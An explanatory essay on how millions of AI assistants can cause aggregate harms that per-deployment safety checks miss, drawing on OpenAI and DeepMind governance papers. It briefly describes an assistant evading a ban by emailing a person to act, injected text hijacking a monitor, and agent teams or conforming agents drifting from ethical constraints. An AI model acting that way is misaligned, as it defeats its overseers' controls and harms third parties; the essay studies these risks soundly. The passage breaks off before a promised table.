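# The aggregate effects of millions of AI assistants, and why checks on single deployments miss them

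## What AI assistants are, and two ways of assessing their risks

An AI assistant is an AI agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf. A user might say "find me a dentist who can see me this week", and the assistant searches for dentists, compares them, fills in the form and books the appointment. Tens of millions of people now delegate tasks to such systems. The aggregate effect of these assistants is their combined effect on a society, which can be bad even when each user is satisfied. For example, queues may get longer, inequality may widen, or public information may get worse.

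Two companies that build AI assistants have published different ways of assessing the risks of assistants. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., December 2023), a white paper from OpenAI, proposes seven practices for keeping an assistant safe and its makers and users accountable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length paper from Google DeepMind, starts with the single assistant and then considers society more broadly.

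The two papers also define their subject differently. Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have taken spoken requests for over a decade, but they used narrow AI for tasks such as turning text into speech and classifying what the speaker wanted. The newer assistants can handle a much wider range of tasks because they run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. A chatbot that only answers questions may run on the same kind of model, but it does not carry out actions for the user.

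Shavit and colleagues write about "agentic AI systems" and treat agenticness as a matter of degree. It has four components: how difficult and varied the goals are that a system can achieve, how complex the environments are in which it can achieve them, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how much it can do without human intervention. For example, a program that plays any board game expertly handles more complex environments than a chess program does, and a car that drives itself in certain conditions is more independent than an ordinary car. Agenticness doesn't imply consciousness, and the goals come from people. On this view, there is no sharp line between chatbots and assistants, which is a reasonable description but makes assistants hard to count.

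### Developer, deployer and user

OpenAI's paper divides control of an assistant among three parties. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds and runs the assistant on top of it, and the user gives the assistant its goals. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer because it trained the underlying model, GPT-4. A software company builds an app around the model, designing the interface, choosing the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request) and supplying a template for the invitation emails. OpenAI hosts the model and connects it to tools, so the two companies share the role of deployer. The customer who asks the app for a meeting on Thursday is the user, and the people who receive the invitations are third parties.

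A deployment is one assistant that one deployer provides to its users, with particular settings and tools. The scheduling app is one deployment, and a shop's refund assistant would be another, even if it also ran on GPT-4.

Separating the roles helps to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose baseline practices for every party, so that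 after an accident one can see who departed from them, and so that at least one person or organisation answers for every uncompensated direct harm. This scheme depends on identifying a harm and tracing it back to somebody who could have stopped it.

An assistant is user-aligned if it reliably pursues its user's goals, whatever the effect on others. The cheesecake assistant failed its user by this standard, because a user-aligned assistant would have bought cream cheese. Gabriel and colleagues set a wider standard, under which an assistant must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. An assistant could therefore satisfy its user completely and still fall short.

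### How many people use assistants that act

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its developer conference on 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". The figure was similar on 2 December, when OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

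Most of that is chat. OpenAI's agents have far fewer users, though the number has grown quickly. Codex, which began as a coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). On 21 July, Hall's *OpenAI launches small business program* (2026) reported that Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for a wider mix of tasks, together had 10 million users. That was nearly double the number from earlier in the month, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. By the September conference, the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

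Thirty-five million is about 3 per cent of 1.2 billion users. The ratio is rough because OpenAI does not always count the groups separately. Its July announcement of more than a billion active users combined ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI anuncia que tiene más de 1,000 millones de usuarios activos* (2026). The number of users is also a poor measure of the number of assistants, because one person can run several. OpenAI noted in June that Codex users were increasingly running multiple tasks in parallel.

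The newest of these products, OpenAI's "dots", moves further from chat. Introduced in September 2026, a dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It monitors connected email and calendars for changes its user may have missed, and it browses websites on its own cloud computer. In December OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. The 100 million subscribers are a rough upper limit on how many people could have a dot, not an estimate of how many do. For late 2026, "tens of millions" is a defensible figure for people who use OpenAI's acting assistants each week, so any argument that assumes a billion is about the future.

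### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues offer their practices as layers of defence, since any one layer may fail. They limit the practices to things people can do around the model and leave out how to train a good one, because they think nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from the training choices well enough to guarantee that behaviour to a deployer.

Before anyone relies on an assistant, the deployer or user should test whether it suits the task. Long tasks make this difficult. If an assistant gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it completes a fifty-step job only about 60 times in 100. One early deployer, building a GPT-4 assistant to troubleshoot problems with Amazon's cloud service, split the job into information gathering, calculation and reasoning, and tested each separately. An assistant could pass all of these tests and still fail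 to chain the parts together, so the paper proposes testing the whole system in conditions as close to real use as possible. Developers and deployers also need to test how much harm a system could enable, for instance through personalised propaganda or cyberattacks.

The paper also proposes limits on an assistant's actions. Where a mistake would do too much harm, as with a large irreversible payment, the user approves the action before it happens. The deployer has to give the user enough context to judge each request, which gets harder as requests pile up and users start approving them without checking. Some actions should be banned entirely, and the developer can build such a limit into the model, the deployer can hard-code it, or the user can set it. Deployers can also make the assistant stop after a set time until a person renews its permission. A capable assistant might get around a ban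 by emailing someone who then takes the forbidden action, so the paper adds controls on the assistant's channels to the outside world.

Developers are mainly responsible for an assistant's default behaviours. People who want help with a cake will not list all their preferences first, so the model needs sensible assumptions. The paper suggests that an assistant should presume its user would rather not spend money and favour the least disruptive way of reaching the goal. Developers and deployers can also train or prompt an assistant to ask when it is unsure, but constant questions are tiresome and may lead users to reveal sensitive information.

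Legibility means that the user can see what the assistant is doing. The deployer provides a log of the assistant's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning, and the user checks both for mistakes. The written reasoning is only partly trustworthy, because models do not always rely on it to reach their answers. It can also run to thousands of words per action. Few users will read that much, so in automatic monitoring the deployer or the user has a second AI system review the first one's reasoning and actions and check whether the actions fit the user's goals. If the monitor is the same model as the assistant, running costs may double, and deployers who compete on price will feel some pressure to skimp on monitoring. Malicious text that hijacks the assistant may also hijack the monitor that reads it.

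Attributability would shift the checking to outsiders. Each running assistant would carry an identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads back to a responsible person. A bank could require the identifier before letting an assistant access an account. The paper acknowledges that this wouldn't help people who never deal with the assistant that harmed them, such as the victims of a hacker who used one to develop an attack.

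Interruptibility, finally, is the ability to switch an assistant off. The user should be able to do so at any time, and the deployer must make sure the assistant stops gracefully. For example, if the user stops the scheduling assistant after it has sent two of five invitations, a prepared script would notify the two guests that the meeting may not take place. Stopping an assistant should also stop any others it has started. If the user cannot or will not act, the deployer or the data centre operator can switch the assistant off.

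In nearly all of these checks, a person or a monitoring program examines a single system's test results, permissions, log or off switch. The closest thing to an exception concerns interruptibility. Shavit and colleagues suggest that shutdowns might start automatically when a risk indicator crosses a threshold, for example when a rush of new jobs arrives from unknown accounts. They compare this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too far. A data-centre operator with such a mechanism would be monitoring many deployments at once, but the paper discusses the idea in only one sentence.

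Three years on, dots come with controls of much the same form. Mediasat reported that the user confirms every payment. An activity view lets users follow a dot's tasks and stop them, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. So a consumer product now includes approval, legibility and interruptibility, and each still concerns one user and that user's assistant. These sources describe one company's product features and don't show what OpenAI monitors across all dots together, or what other companies advise their deployers to do.

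### Effects on people outside the deployment

The television refund benefits the user. But if millions of assistants filed such claims and shops responded by ending price matching, customers who never had an assistant would lose the discount too. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A wood stove, for example, warms one household but fills the street with smoke. Externalities can also be welcome, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door.

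Sometimes the people who cause a harm also suffer it. When someone near the front of a concert audience stands up for a better view, the people behind have to stand to see past them, and soon the whole audience is standing with roughly the view it had while seated. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party does best by acting selfishly, yet all do worse than if all had cooperated. The standing crowd is also in equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its behaviour alone, because the first person to sit down would see only the backs of the people in front.

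Shavit and colleagues take up effects of this sort in the last part of their paper, under the name of indirect impacts. They mean impacts that result collectively from the use of many AI systems and from society's reaction to that use. They name four:

- Adoption races resemble the concert. A software company that thinks its rival lets assistants write code unsupervised may feel forced to do the same, security flaws included, although each company would prefer to go slower.
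- Labour displacement and differential adoption rates concern who gains and who loses. Assistants may take over jobs or make workers' skills less rare, and some people and firms will be able to get more out of them than others. The paper allows that assistants could also narrow gaps, much as smartphones brought the internet to people who had lacked it.
- Shifts in the balance between offence and defence would follow if assistants automated one side of a contest faster than the other. Human staff can still monitor for cyberattacks largely because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. The shift could favour the defenders instead.
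- Correlated failures happen when many systems fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a cause, such as similar training data or the same power supply.

OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" does consider aggregate effects. It warns that its seven practices are insufficient even for the systems of 2023. It says the practices may partly address the indirect impacts. A company that tested its coding assistant properly, for example, would ship fewer flaws. But the paper expects a full answer to need other strategies, including collaboration across the industry and measures by society at large. For correlated failures, it suggests monitoring the whole population of assistants as a first step. The paper spends about nine pages on the practices, mostly naming who is responsible for them, but only two and a half on the indirect impacts, where it mostly assigns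 no responsibility.

### Part V of the Google DeepMind paper

Gabriel and colleagues' paper has 211 pages before the bibliography, compared with 19 in OpenAI's, and its scope widens in stages. After an account of the technology, Part III deals with value alignment, well-being, safety and malicious use. Part IV is about one person and one assistant, and covers manipulation, anthropomorphism (treating the assistant as if it were human), trust and privacy. Part V, "AI Assistants and Society", takes up a little over a quarter of the paper. Its six chapters study the whole population of assistants, together with the people who use them and those who do not.

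The chapter on cooperation covers interactions between assistants that act for different people. Failures to coordinate could produce collective action problems, but the chapter also suggests that cooperative assistants might find common ground that was previously out of reach. The next topic is access and opportunity. Because an assistant may give its user abilities that others lack, the paper calls for broad access to the technology and for designers to consider non-users as well as users. OpenAI's scheme of roles includes third parties who interact with an assistant, but it leaves out people who have no assistant and never deal with one. Those people can still lose a job or a discount because of assistants.

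Misinformation, economic impact and environmental impact each have a chapter that begins with AI in general before turning to what assistants would add. Environmental impact is the easiest to grasp because much of it comes from adding up the electricity used by each request. One request uses little, and the total depends on how many requests people make. Cooperation differs because it involves emergent effects, which are not present in any one assistant alone. For example, two assistants might outbid each other for the same concert ticket.

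In the last chapter of Part V, on evaluation, Gabriel and colleagues argue that existing methods focus on the model and so are less sensitive to how an assistant may underperform as part of a wider system of people and institutions. They call this an "evaluation gap" and recommend research on how people and assistants interact, on many assistants together, and on effects across a society.

Both papers' lists cover work and unequal access, but OpenAI's list of four omits environmental impact, and Part V has no separate chapter on correlated failures or the balance between offence and defence. The more important difference is in what a reader can do with each list. A deployer who plans to launch next month can follow OpenAI's practices by testing the assistant, limiting its permissions, keeping a ledger, attaching an identifier and building a stop button. Gabriel and colleagues address their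 recommendations to researchers, developers, policymakers and the public, and much of what they want, such as broad access, is beyond any single deployer's power. A deployer who wanted to act on Part V would also lack the necessary information. The company behind a refund assistant can read its own logs, but it cannot learn from them how many other companies' assistants are writing to the same shops.

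## Why safe single deployments do not add up to a safe whole

Suppose a town has 400 restaurant tables, and 300 parties want to eat out on Friday. One user's assistant reserves three tables so that she can choose between them at six o'clock, and then cancels the other two. The other 299 parties reserve one table each. Together they reserve 302 tables, everybody eats, and someone testing the assistant would conclude that it harms nobody. If all 300 parties have an assistant that does the same, the first 133 parties take 399 tables, the next party gets the last one, and the remaining 166 find the town full. At six o'clock 266 tables come free, but by then most of the 166 have made other plans.

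Every assistant in the second case is user-aligned and tries to do the same thing as the assistant in the first, so the harm comes from how many there are.

### What a passed test guarantees

The general argument needs a little notation. Suppose that each party's assistant comes from a different deployer, so that the town has N = 300 deployments. Write a_i for what deployment i does, and E for its surroundings, which include the free tables and everybody else's behaviour. The harm that deployment i causes is h_i(a_i; E). Someone working through a per-deployment checklist takes the surroundings as they are today, E_0, and checks that

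h_i(a_i; E_0) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest harm the tester will accept. Society bears the total, H(a_1, ..., a_N), and the surroundings themselves depend on what all the deployments do.

If all N deployments pass, the total harm H is at most Nτ, provided that H is the sum of the h_i and the surroundings stay at E_0 however many assistants are at work. In the town, the surroundings don't stay at E_0. Each assistant causes no harm on its own, so all 300 would pass even at τ = 0, and no stricter limit is possible. The bound would then be 300 × 0 = 0, yet 166 parties would still go without a table.

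Even when both conditions hold, Nτ may be large. A tester might reasonably tolerate a deployment that wastes one hour of strangers' time each week. A hundred thousand such deployments could waste 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 2,500 people.

This argument is about what a passed test guarantees, and it doesn't predict harm. Surroundings can also change in helpful ways. For example, restaurants might start charging deposits, which would stop the triple bookings. In the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) agrees with the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate, but adds that institutions also adapt to new incentives, and that their adaptations can create new risks. A family that cancels because a child is ill, for instance, would also lose its deposit.

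### A harm too rare for the test

The simplest aggregate effect is a rare harm repeated across many users, which can happen even if their surroundings stay the same. Suppose an assistant harms one user in a million each week, say by sending a private document to the wrong person. That would mean 1,200 cases a week among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 62,000 a year, and 35 cases a week among the 35 million users of OpenAI's agents.

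If a harm occurs once in a million user-weeks, a developer who simulates 10,000 user-weeks before release has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no cases, since (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. Finding no cases rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about three in 10,000. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would suffer 360,000 cases a week. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of the one-in-a-million harm, the developer would need to simulate about three million user-weeks.

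Real testing methods have the same limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses samples of real past conversations to estimate how a model will behave in use. According to the paper, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it is roughly one in ten.

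Better statistics can help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, instead of only counting the bad responses. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for far more queries than were tested. The forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from 10,000 test queries to 10 million. That is a large gain, but 1.2 billion users send many times 10 million queries in a week.

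The 1,200 weekly cases are an aggregate effect but not an emergent one, because they would happen even if no user's assistant affected another's. With half as many users, there would be half as many cases, but each user's risk would still be one in a million. In the restaurant example, each party's risk depends on how many other parties book extra tables. If only 50 of the 300 parties book three tables, they all together book 150 + 250 = 400 tables and everybody eats. If all 300 book three, 166 parties go without.

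The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a harm is just the sum of individual failures, a developer can reduce it without anyone else's cooperation by making the model fail less often. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a related distinction between behaviour that arises from one agent and its tools or memory, and patterns that arise between agents. Its example of such a pattern is a false belief that spreads through a population of agents, none of which would have spread misinformation independently. Testing a single agent could not produce this spread, however long the test ran.

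### Five assumptions behind a checklist

A per-deployment checklist can catch only harm that is visible in a single deployment. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a case it would miss, in which AI agents draw on a shared reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals deplete the reserve, and service gets worse for the whole group. Anyone reading a single agent's log would find only reasonable withdrawals.

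Harm can also come from a combination of abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, the third of which requires both of the others. Suppose one assistant can read a company's customer list but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send outside emails but cannot read the list. They can leak the list only by working together. This couldn't happen if every capability depended on just one other, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the pair could reach. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group.

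A proof of this kind needs only one counterexample, so we can't infer from either result how often real combinations go wrong. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested some by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents. The teams worked either as a consultancy proposing business solutions or as a software company building products. They achieved the business goals more effectively than the single agents but complied less well with the ethical specifications that their models' developer had trained them to follow. The transcripts suggested that compliance was lower because agents working on a narrow part of the problem lost sight of the ethical constraints on the whole, and because well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

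*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can push a population of individually aligned agents into a persistent misaligned state. As Großmann explains, an agent counts as aligned in that work merely if it follows its own default position. He also concedes that none of the studies he cites, including the one on AI organisations, shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments are good evidence against the assumption that safe components combine into safe systems, which *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls the "compositionality assumption". They are weaker evidence about millions of assistants belonging to strangers. A company can test its own team of agents as a whole, but nobody can test all the assistants in a country together.

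The next assumption is that the surroundings stay fixed, but even a single system can change them. Großmann describes a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. The software sends more police to a district, the police observe more crime there, and the software uses those observations to send still more police. This loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. With many assistants, each one's surroundings also include all the others. A simulation built on past conversations leaves this out, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* itself lists new applications, new tools and world events among the things that can make past traffic a poor guide. Daily contact with assistants may also make people more willing to let machines decide for them, which would change the values by which people judge the assistants.

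A tester who examines deployments separately also treats their failures as independent. Separate tests can measure how often each deployment fails, but not how often all will fail together. An average of 1,200 cases a week could mean about 1,200 every week, or none for ten years and then 624,000 in one week. Shavit and colleagues say such failures are hard to guard against because they depend jointly on the system and a changing environment.

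The fourth assumption is that checks on a deployment can see the people it harms. The 166 parties without a table don't appear in the logs of the assistants that booked three tables. A monitor that compares such an assistant's actions with its user's goals would find nothing wrong, since the user wanted a choice of restaurants and got one. Gabriel and colleagues point out that evaluation has material consequences, since a designer may fix a fault it finds or a regulator may step in. Harms to third parties get less attention as long as nobody evaluates them. Gabriel and colleagues think the risk of favouring users over non-users is greatest where the harm is spread thinly over many people. A person who loses ten minutes to other people's assistants has little reason to complain and wouldn't know whom to complain to. For harms that evaluators miss, Gabriel and colleagues recommend accident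 logs and ways for people to seek redress, but both depend on somebody noticing that an assistant was involved.

Finally, the scheme that Shavit and colleagues propose assumes that someone departed from good practice and can be blamed, but in the town no one did. All 300 deployers tested their assistants, every assistant pursued its own user's goals, and no single booking turned 166 parties away. Großmann warns against inferring from a bad result that the assistants must have been misaligned, because if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, nobody can test the claim. He draws a comparison with negligence law, where a court judges an action by what people could have known at the time. He thinks that those who deploy agents should remain accountable for the effects, but he doesn't say how to divide a joint effect among 300 deployers. Companies also can't prevent some of these failures,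 because they arise between agents, where no one organisation's controls can reach, according to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

### From one user's problem to a moving system

Gabriel and colleagues describe the two views as two kinds of mathematical problem. They treat user alignment, in what they admit is a caricature, as constrained optimisation. The assistant looks for the action that best serves its user's goals within the limits set by society's laws and values. The calculation involves one user and one assistant, and they note that this approach has worked well for chatbots.

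Cooperation among many assistants is instead a problem about a dynamical system, meaning a system whose current state determines how it changes next. Everyone acts on the present situation, and their combined actions create a new one that everyone then responds to. The aggregate effect depends on where this process settles. Suppose most parties in the town start by booking one table. When some have to stay home one Friday, their assistants book earlier the following week and book three tables. This leaves more people at home, who then do the same, until everybody books three tables. This is an equilibrium, because a party that went back to booking one would lose its choice of restaurant and gain nothing. At every step, each assistant has solved its own user's optimisation problem.

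Gabriel and colleagues accept that adding another constraint, such as a ban on holding more than one table, works where people can write the rule down, as with the law that shoppers must pay for what they take. They doubt that it works generally. For example, whether someone should buy a ticket for a neighbourhood fireworks show that they can see well from the street depends on local custom and on what the neighbours do. Because the answer can change, Gabriel and colleagues don't expect a list of constraints drawn up in advance to guarantee ethical behaviour in such cases.

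Gabriel and colleagues say that bringing assistants into society can be seen as a "wicked problem", a term introduced by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber in 1973. Nobody can foresee the solution to a wicked problem, so people have to try something, collect data on what happens and try again. Gabriel and colleagues think laboratory tests may largely solve the alignment problem for a single assistant, but that small controlled experiments cannot feasibly model the effects on a whole society. They recommend scepticism about any safety claim made before deployment, and continuous monitoring afterwards that includes people who don't use assistants.

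The label fits some aggregate effects better than others. Anyone who knows the number of requests and the electricity each one uses can estimate the total, and the restaurant problem can be worked out by hand in a minute. Forecasting gets hard when people and institutions respond in new ways, because there is no past behaviour to extrapolate from.

Learning by trial has a drawback known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. OpenAI had only about three months to learn from a smaller group between the launch of its dots and the worldwide release to Plus subscribers. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that trial and error has to be deliberate, so that it yields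 information before undesirable features become embedded. They suggest that regulators may need the power to make a developer roll back a deployment, much as an aircraft manufacturer may have to recall a product.

### Bank supervision before 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators mainly checked banks one at a time and missed the risk to the system as a whole. Each bank had to hold enough capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, to cover losses on its own loans and investments. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that the term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market.

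A small example shows what that approach missed. A bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and the rules require capital of at least 8 per cent of assets. It loses 1, which leaves capital of 7 on assets of 99, or about 7.1 per cent. To comply again, it sells assets worth 11.5 and uses the money to repay debt. It now has capital of 7 on assets of 87.5, exactly 8 per cent. For one bank in a calm market, that is prudent. But suppose many banks take the same loss and sell the same kinds of assets at once, and the price falls by 2 per cent. Each bank loses another 1.75 on its remaining assets, which leaves capital of 5.25 on assets of 85.75, or about 6.1 per cent. Each bank's capital ratio is now lower than before it sold anything, and under the rules it has to sell more.

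Here E is the market price. A supervisor examining one bank could treat the price as given, but in 2008 waves of forced selling pushed prices down. Governments then set up bodies to monitor the whole financial system, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board. They also kept the checks on individual banks, because a single bank's failure can still bring down others.

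The precedent supports the logic of the argument better than it supports any forecast about assistants. Banks owe one another money and hold the same securities, so trouble at one can spread directly to others. Many assistants will have no such link. The supervisors also knew which banks existed and could demand to see their accounts, an advantage nobody has with assistants.

### Asking "what if everyone did this?"

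Perhaps a checklist needs only one more question: "what if everyone did this?" Philosophers have long used it to test whether an action is fair, and Kant built a moral principle on a version of it. In the notation above, a deployer would estimate H(a, a, ..., a), the total harm if every deployment did a, as well as h_i(a; E_0), the harm of doing a in today's surroundings.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same would catch many problems. The deployer of the restaurant assistant would see that 300 parties cannot hold three tables each when there are only 400 tables, and could change the default to one. A team designing an assistant to claim refunds could ask what shops would do if every customer claimed every refund. For design choices, a deployer who asks what would happen if everyone ran on the same model will notice that one flaw could affect everyone. Asking the question requires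 no new data, and it would have fitted easily among those OpenAI listed under each of its practices in 2023.

Imagining many copies of one assistant would miss harms that come from differences between assistants. The assistant that can read the customer list is harmless if every assistant is like it, and so is the one that can send outside emails, but together they could leak the list. This exercise would also miss the effects of the order in which agents act. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that the output of some multi-agent systems varies dramatically when the same agents take their turns in a different order.

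The question would also raise false alarms. Booking a dentist for nine o'clock on Monday is fine, even though there would be chaos if everyone booked the same one, because that isn't going to happen. A useful test has to account for how many others will really do the same, which a lone deployer usually cannot find out. In the town, 50 triple bookers do no harm, but 300 do a lot. A deployer with 20 customers there knows about those 20, but the total could be 40 or 240, depending on its competitors. How much each additional triple booker matters also depends on the ratio of tables to parties, which changes from Friday to Saturday.

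Other people are better placed to know. For example, the operator of a booking site used by all the restaurants could count the tables each party holds. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a similar case in which AI agents trade in a prediction market (a market for bets on future events). If the agents follow early bets and ignore minority views, the market's operator could delay showing them what others have bet. The deployer of one trading agent can't see that pattern or impose the delay. Large developers see more than deployers do, but each sees only its own traffic.

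Suppose, though, that a deployer does know the numbers and has its assistant book only one table while the rest go on booking three. The next 133 parties take the remaining 399 tables, so 134 parties have a table, exactly as before, and 166 still have none. The restraint has helped nobody, and the deployer's own customer has lost her choice of restaurant and may well switch to a competitor. The adoption race that Shavit and colleagues describe between software companies works the same way. A company that asks what would happen if everyone did this learns that the race is bad for all, which it may already know, but gets no reason to drop out alone.

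Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to impose such constraints, or the companies have to agree on them, with penalties so that no provider can gain by breaking them on its users' behalf. In the town, the booking site would only need to accept one reservation per party for each evening. The 300 parties would then hold 300 tables, and no deployer would lose a customer by complying.

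## When each assistant serves its user and everyone ends up worse off

In the town with 400 tables, a deployer whose assistant booked only one table helped nobody and left its own customer without a choice of restaurant. Economists study this kind of conflict with a simple model called the public-goods game. Suppose four shopkeepers on one street have £10 each, which they can keep or put into a shared pot for better street lighting. The lighting brings in customers, so each £1 in the pot produces £1.60 in extra profit. All four shops share this profit equally, including any that paid nothing. Each shopkeeper has an assistant told to make the shop as much money as possible.

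If all four contribute, the pot of £40 yields £64, and each shop ends with £16. If none does, each still has its £10. If three contribute, their £30 yields £48, or £12 for every shop, so the shop that kept its money ends with £22 and the others with £12. What one assistant can earn for its shop depends on how many of the other three contribute:

| Other shops that contribute | This shop contributes | This shop keeps its £10 |
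|---|---|---|
| 0 | £4 | £10 |
| 1 | £8 | £14 |
| 2 | £12 | £18 |
| 3 | £16 | £22 |

In every row, a shop is £6 better off keeping its money, because a £10 contribution yields £16 but only £4 of that goes to the shop that paid. A user-aligned assistant therefore keeps the money (game theorists say it "defects"), whatever the others do. When all four assistants do this, each shop ends with £10 instead of the £16 it would have if all four contributed. This is an equilibrium, because a shop that contributed alone would end with £4.

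More generally, with n participants and a multiplier of k, a contributor gets back k/n pounds for each pound they put in. The group gains whenever k is above 1, but the contributor loses money whenever k is below n. On a street of 64 shops with the same multiplier, a contributor would get back 2.5p for each pound.

The result depends on what the users want. If a shopkeeper cares more about the street than about £6, a user-aligned assistant will contribute. Repetition can also help. If the shops face the same choice every year, an assistant might contribute for as long as the others do. But with four shops, an assistant that stops contributing to punish one also leaves the two that paid with less money.

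### Norms that assistants can bypass

The local council could settle the matter by taxing all four shops, and developers could build such a legal duty into assistants as a constraint. For dilemmas that no law settles, such as how fast a country should give up polluting energy, Gabriel and colleagues think an assistant would have to consider its effect on other people and adapt along with them.

People often contribute even when no law requires it. A shopkeeper who never pays for the lighting has to face the other three every morning, and may need a favour from them next month. Gabriel and colleagues worry that assistants will give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the norms and reputations that usually restrain them. They compare this to software that buys tickets in bulk for resale, at the expense of people who wanted to see the show. Users may also be unaware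 of the choices their assistants make. If the shopkeeper asked only for the most profitable use of £10, she may never learn that her assistant turned down the lighting fund.

Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to learn social norms, apply them to new situations and keep up as the norms change, even if that sometimes means refusing a user's wish. If only one developer did this, it might lose users to a competitor whose assistant never refused.

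### Adoption races

Companies racing to adopt coding assistants face similar pressure, and each stops supervising its assistants because it thinks its rival has. Shavit and colleagues point out that these assistants can succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases, which a company under pressure may miss or ignore.

Whether the race is like the shopkeepers' game depends on what a company would do if it knew that its rival was being careful. If it would still be careless to win customers, then carelessness is the better choice whatever the rival does, and only a penalty or a binding agreement will help. But perhaps it would rather be careful as long as its rival is. Then there are two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both are careless, and a false rumour could move them from the first to the second. To stay careful, they would need only credible evidence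 of each other's reviews, for instance from an outside auditor. Shavit and colleagues' description, in which each company would have preferred to go slower, fits both cases.

### When users copy whoever does best

Competition can also affect how people instruct their assistants. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with three large language models (LLMs), the kind of foundation model behind most assistants: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model the rules of a game and asked for a strategy with either a Collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a Selfish one. The same model then turned its description into a short program. Since the programs could play without further calls to the model, the researchers could afford groups of up to 256 players.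 They generated 9,216 strategies in all, for three games of 20 rounds:

- In the public-goods game, the multiplier was 2.
- In the collective-risk game, the group avoided a disaster if at least half of the players contributed.
- In the common-pool game, players harvested lightly or heavily from a stock, such as a forest, that regrew unless they depleted it.

Players could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Assistants that share an online service would be in a similar position. Willis and colleagues point out that web crawlers collecting LLM training data have already sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

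As the share of Selfish strategies in a group grew, total payoffs fell for all three models, though not equally. In the public-goods game, groups of mostly Selfish GPT strategies earned nearly the lowest total possible. Groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all were Selfish, because those strategies were more inclined to start by cooperating. Well-intentioned strategies could also lower the total by contributing more than the group needed. In a collective-risk game with four players, two contributions are enough, and the group earns 10 points in a round if two players contribute but only 8 if all four do.

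The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user played four games, then looked at one other user, picked at random, and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The table shows where this process had settled after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Payoffs run from the lowest possible total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

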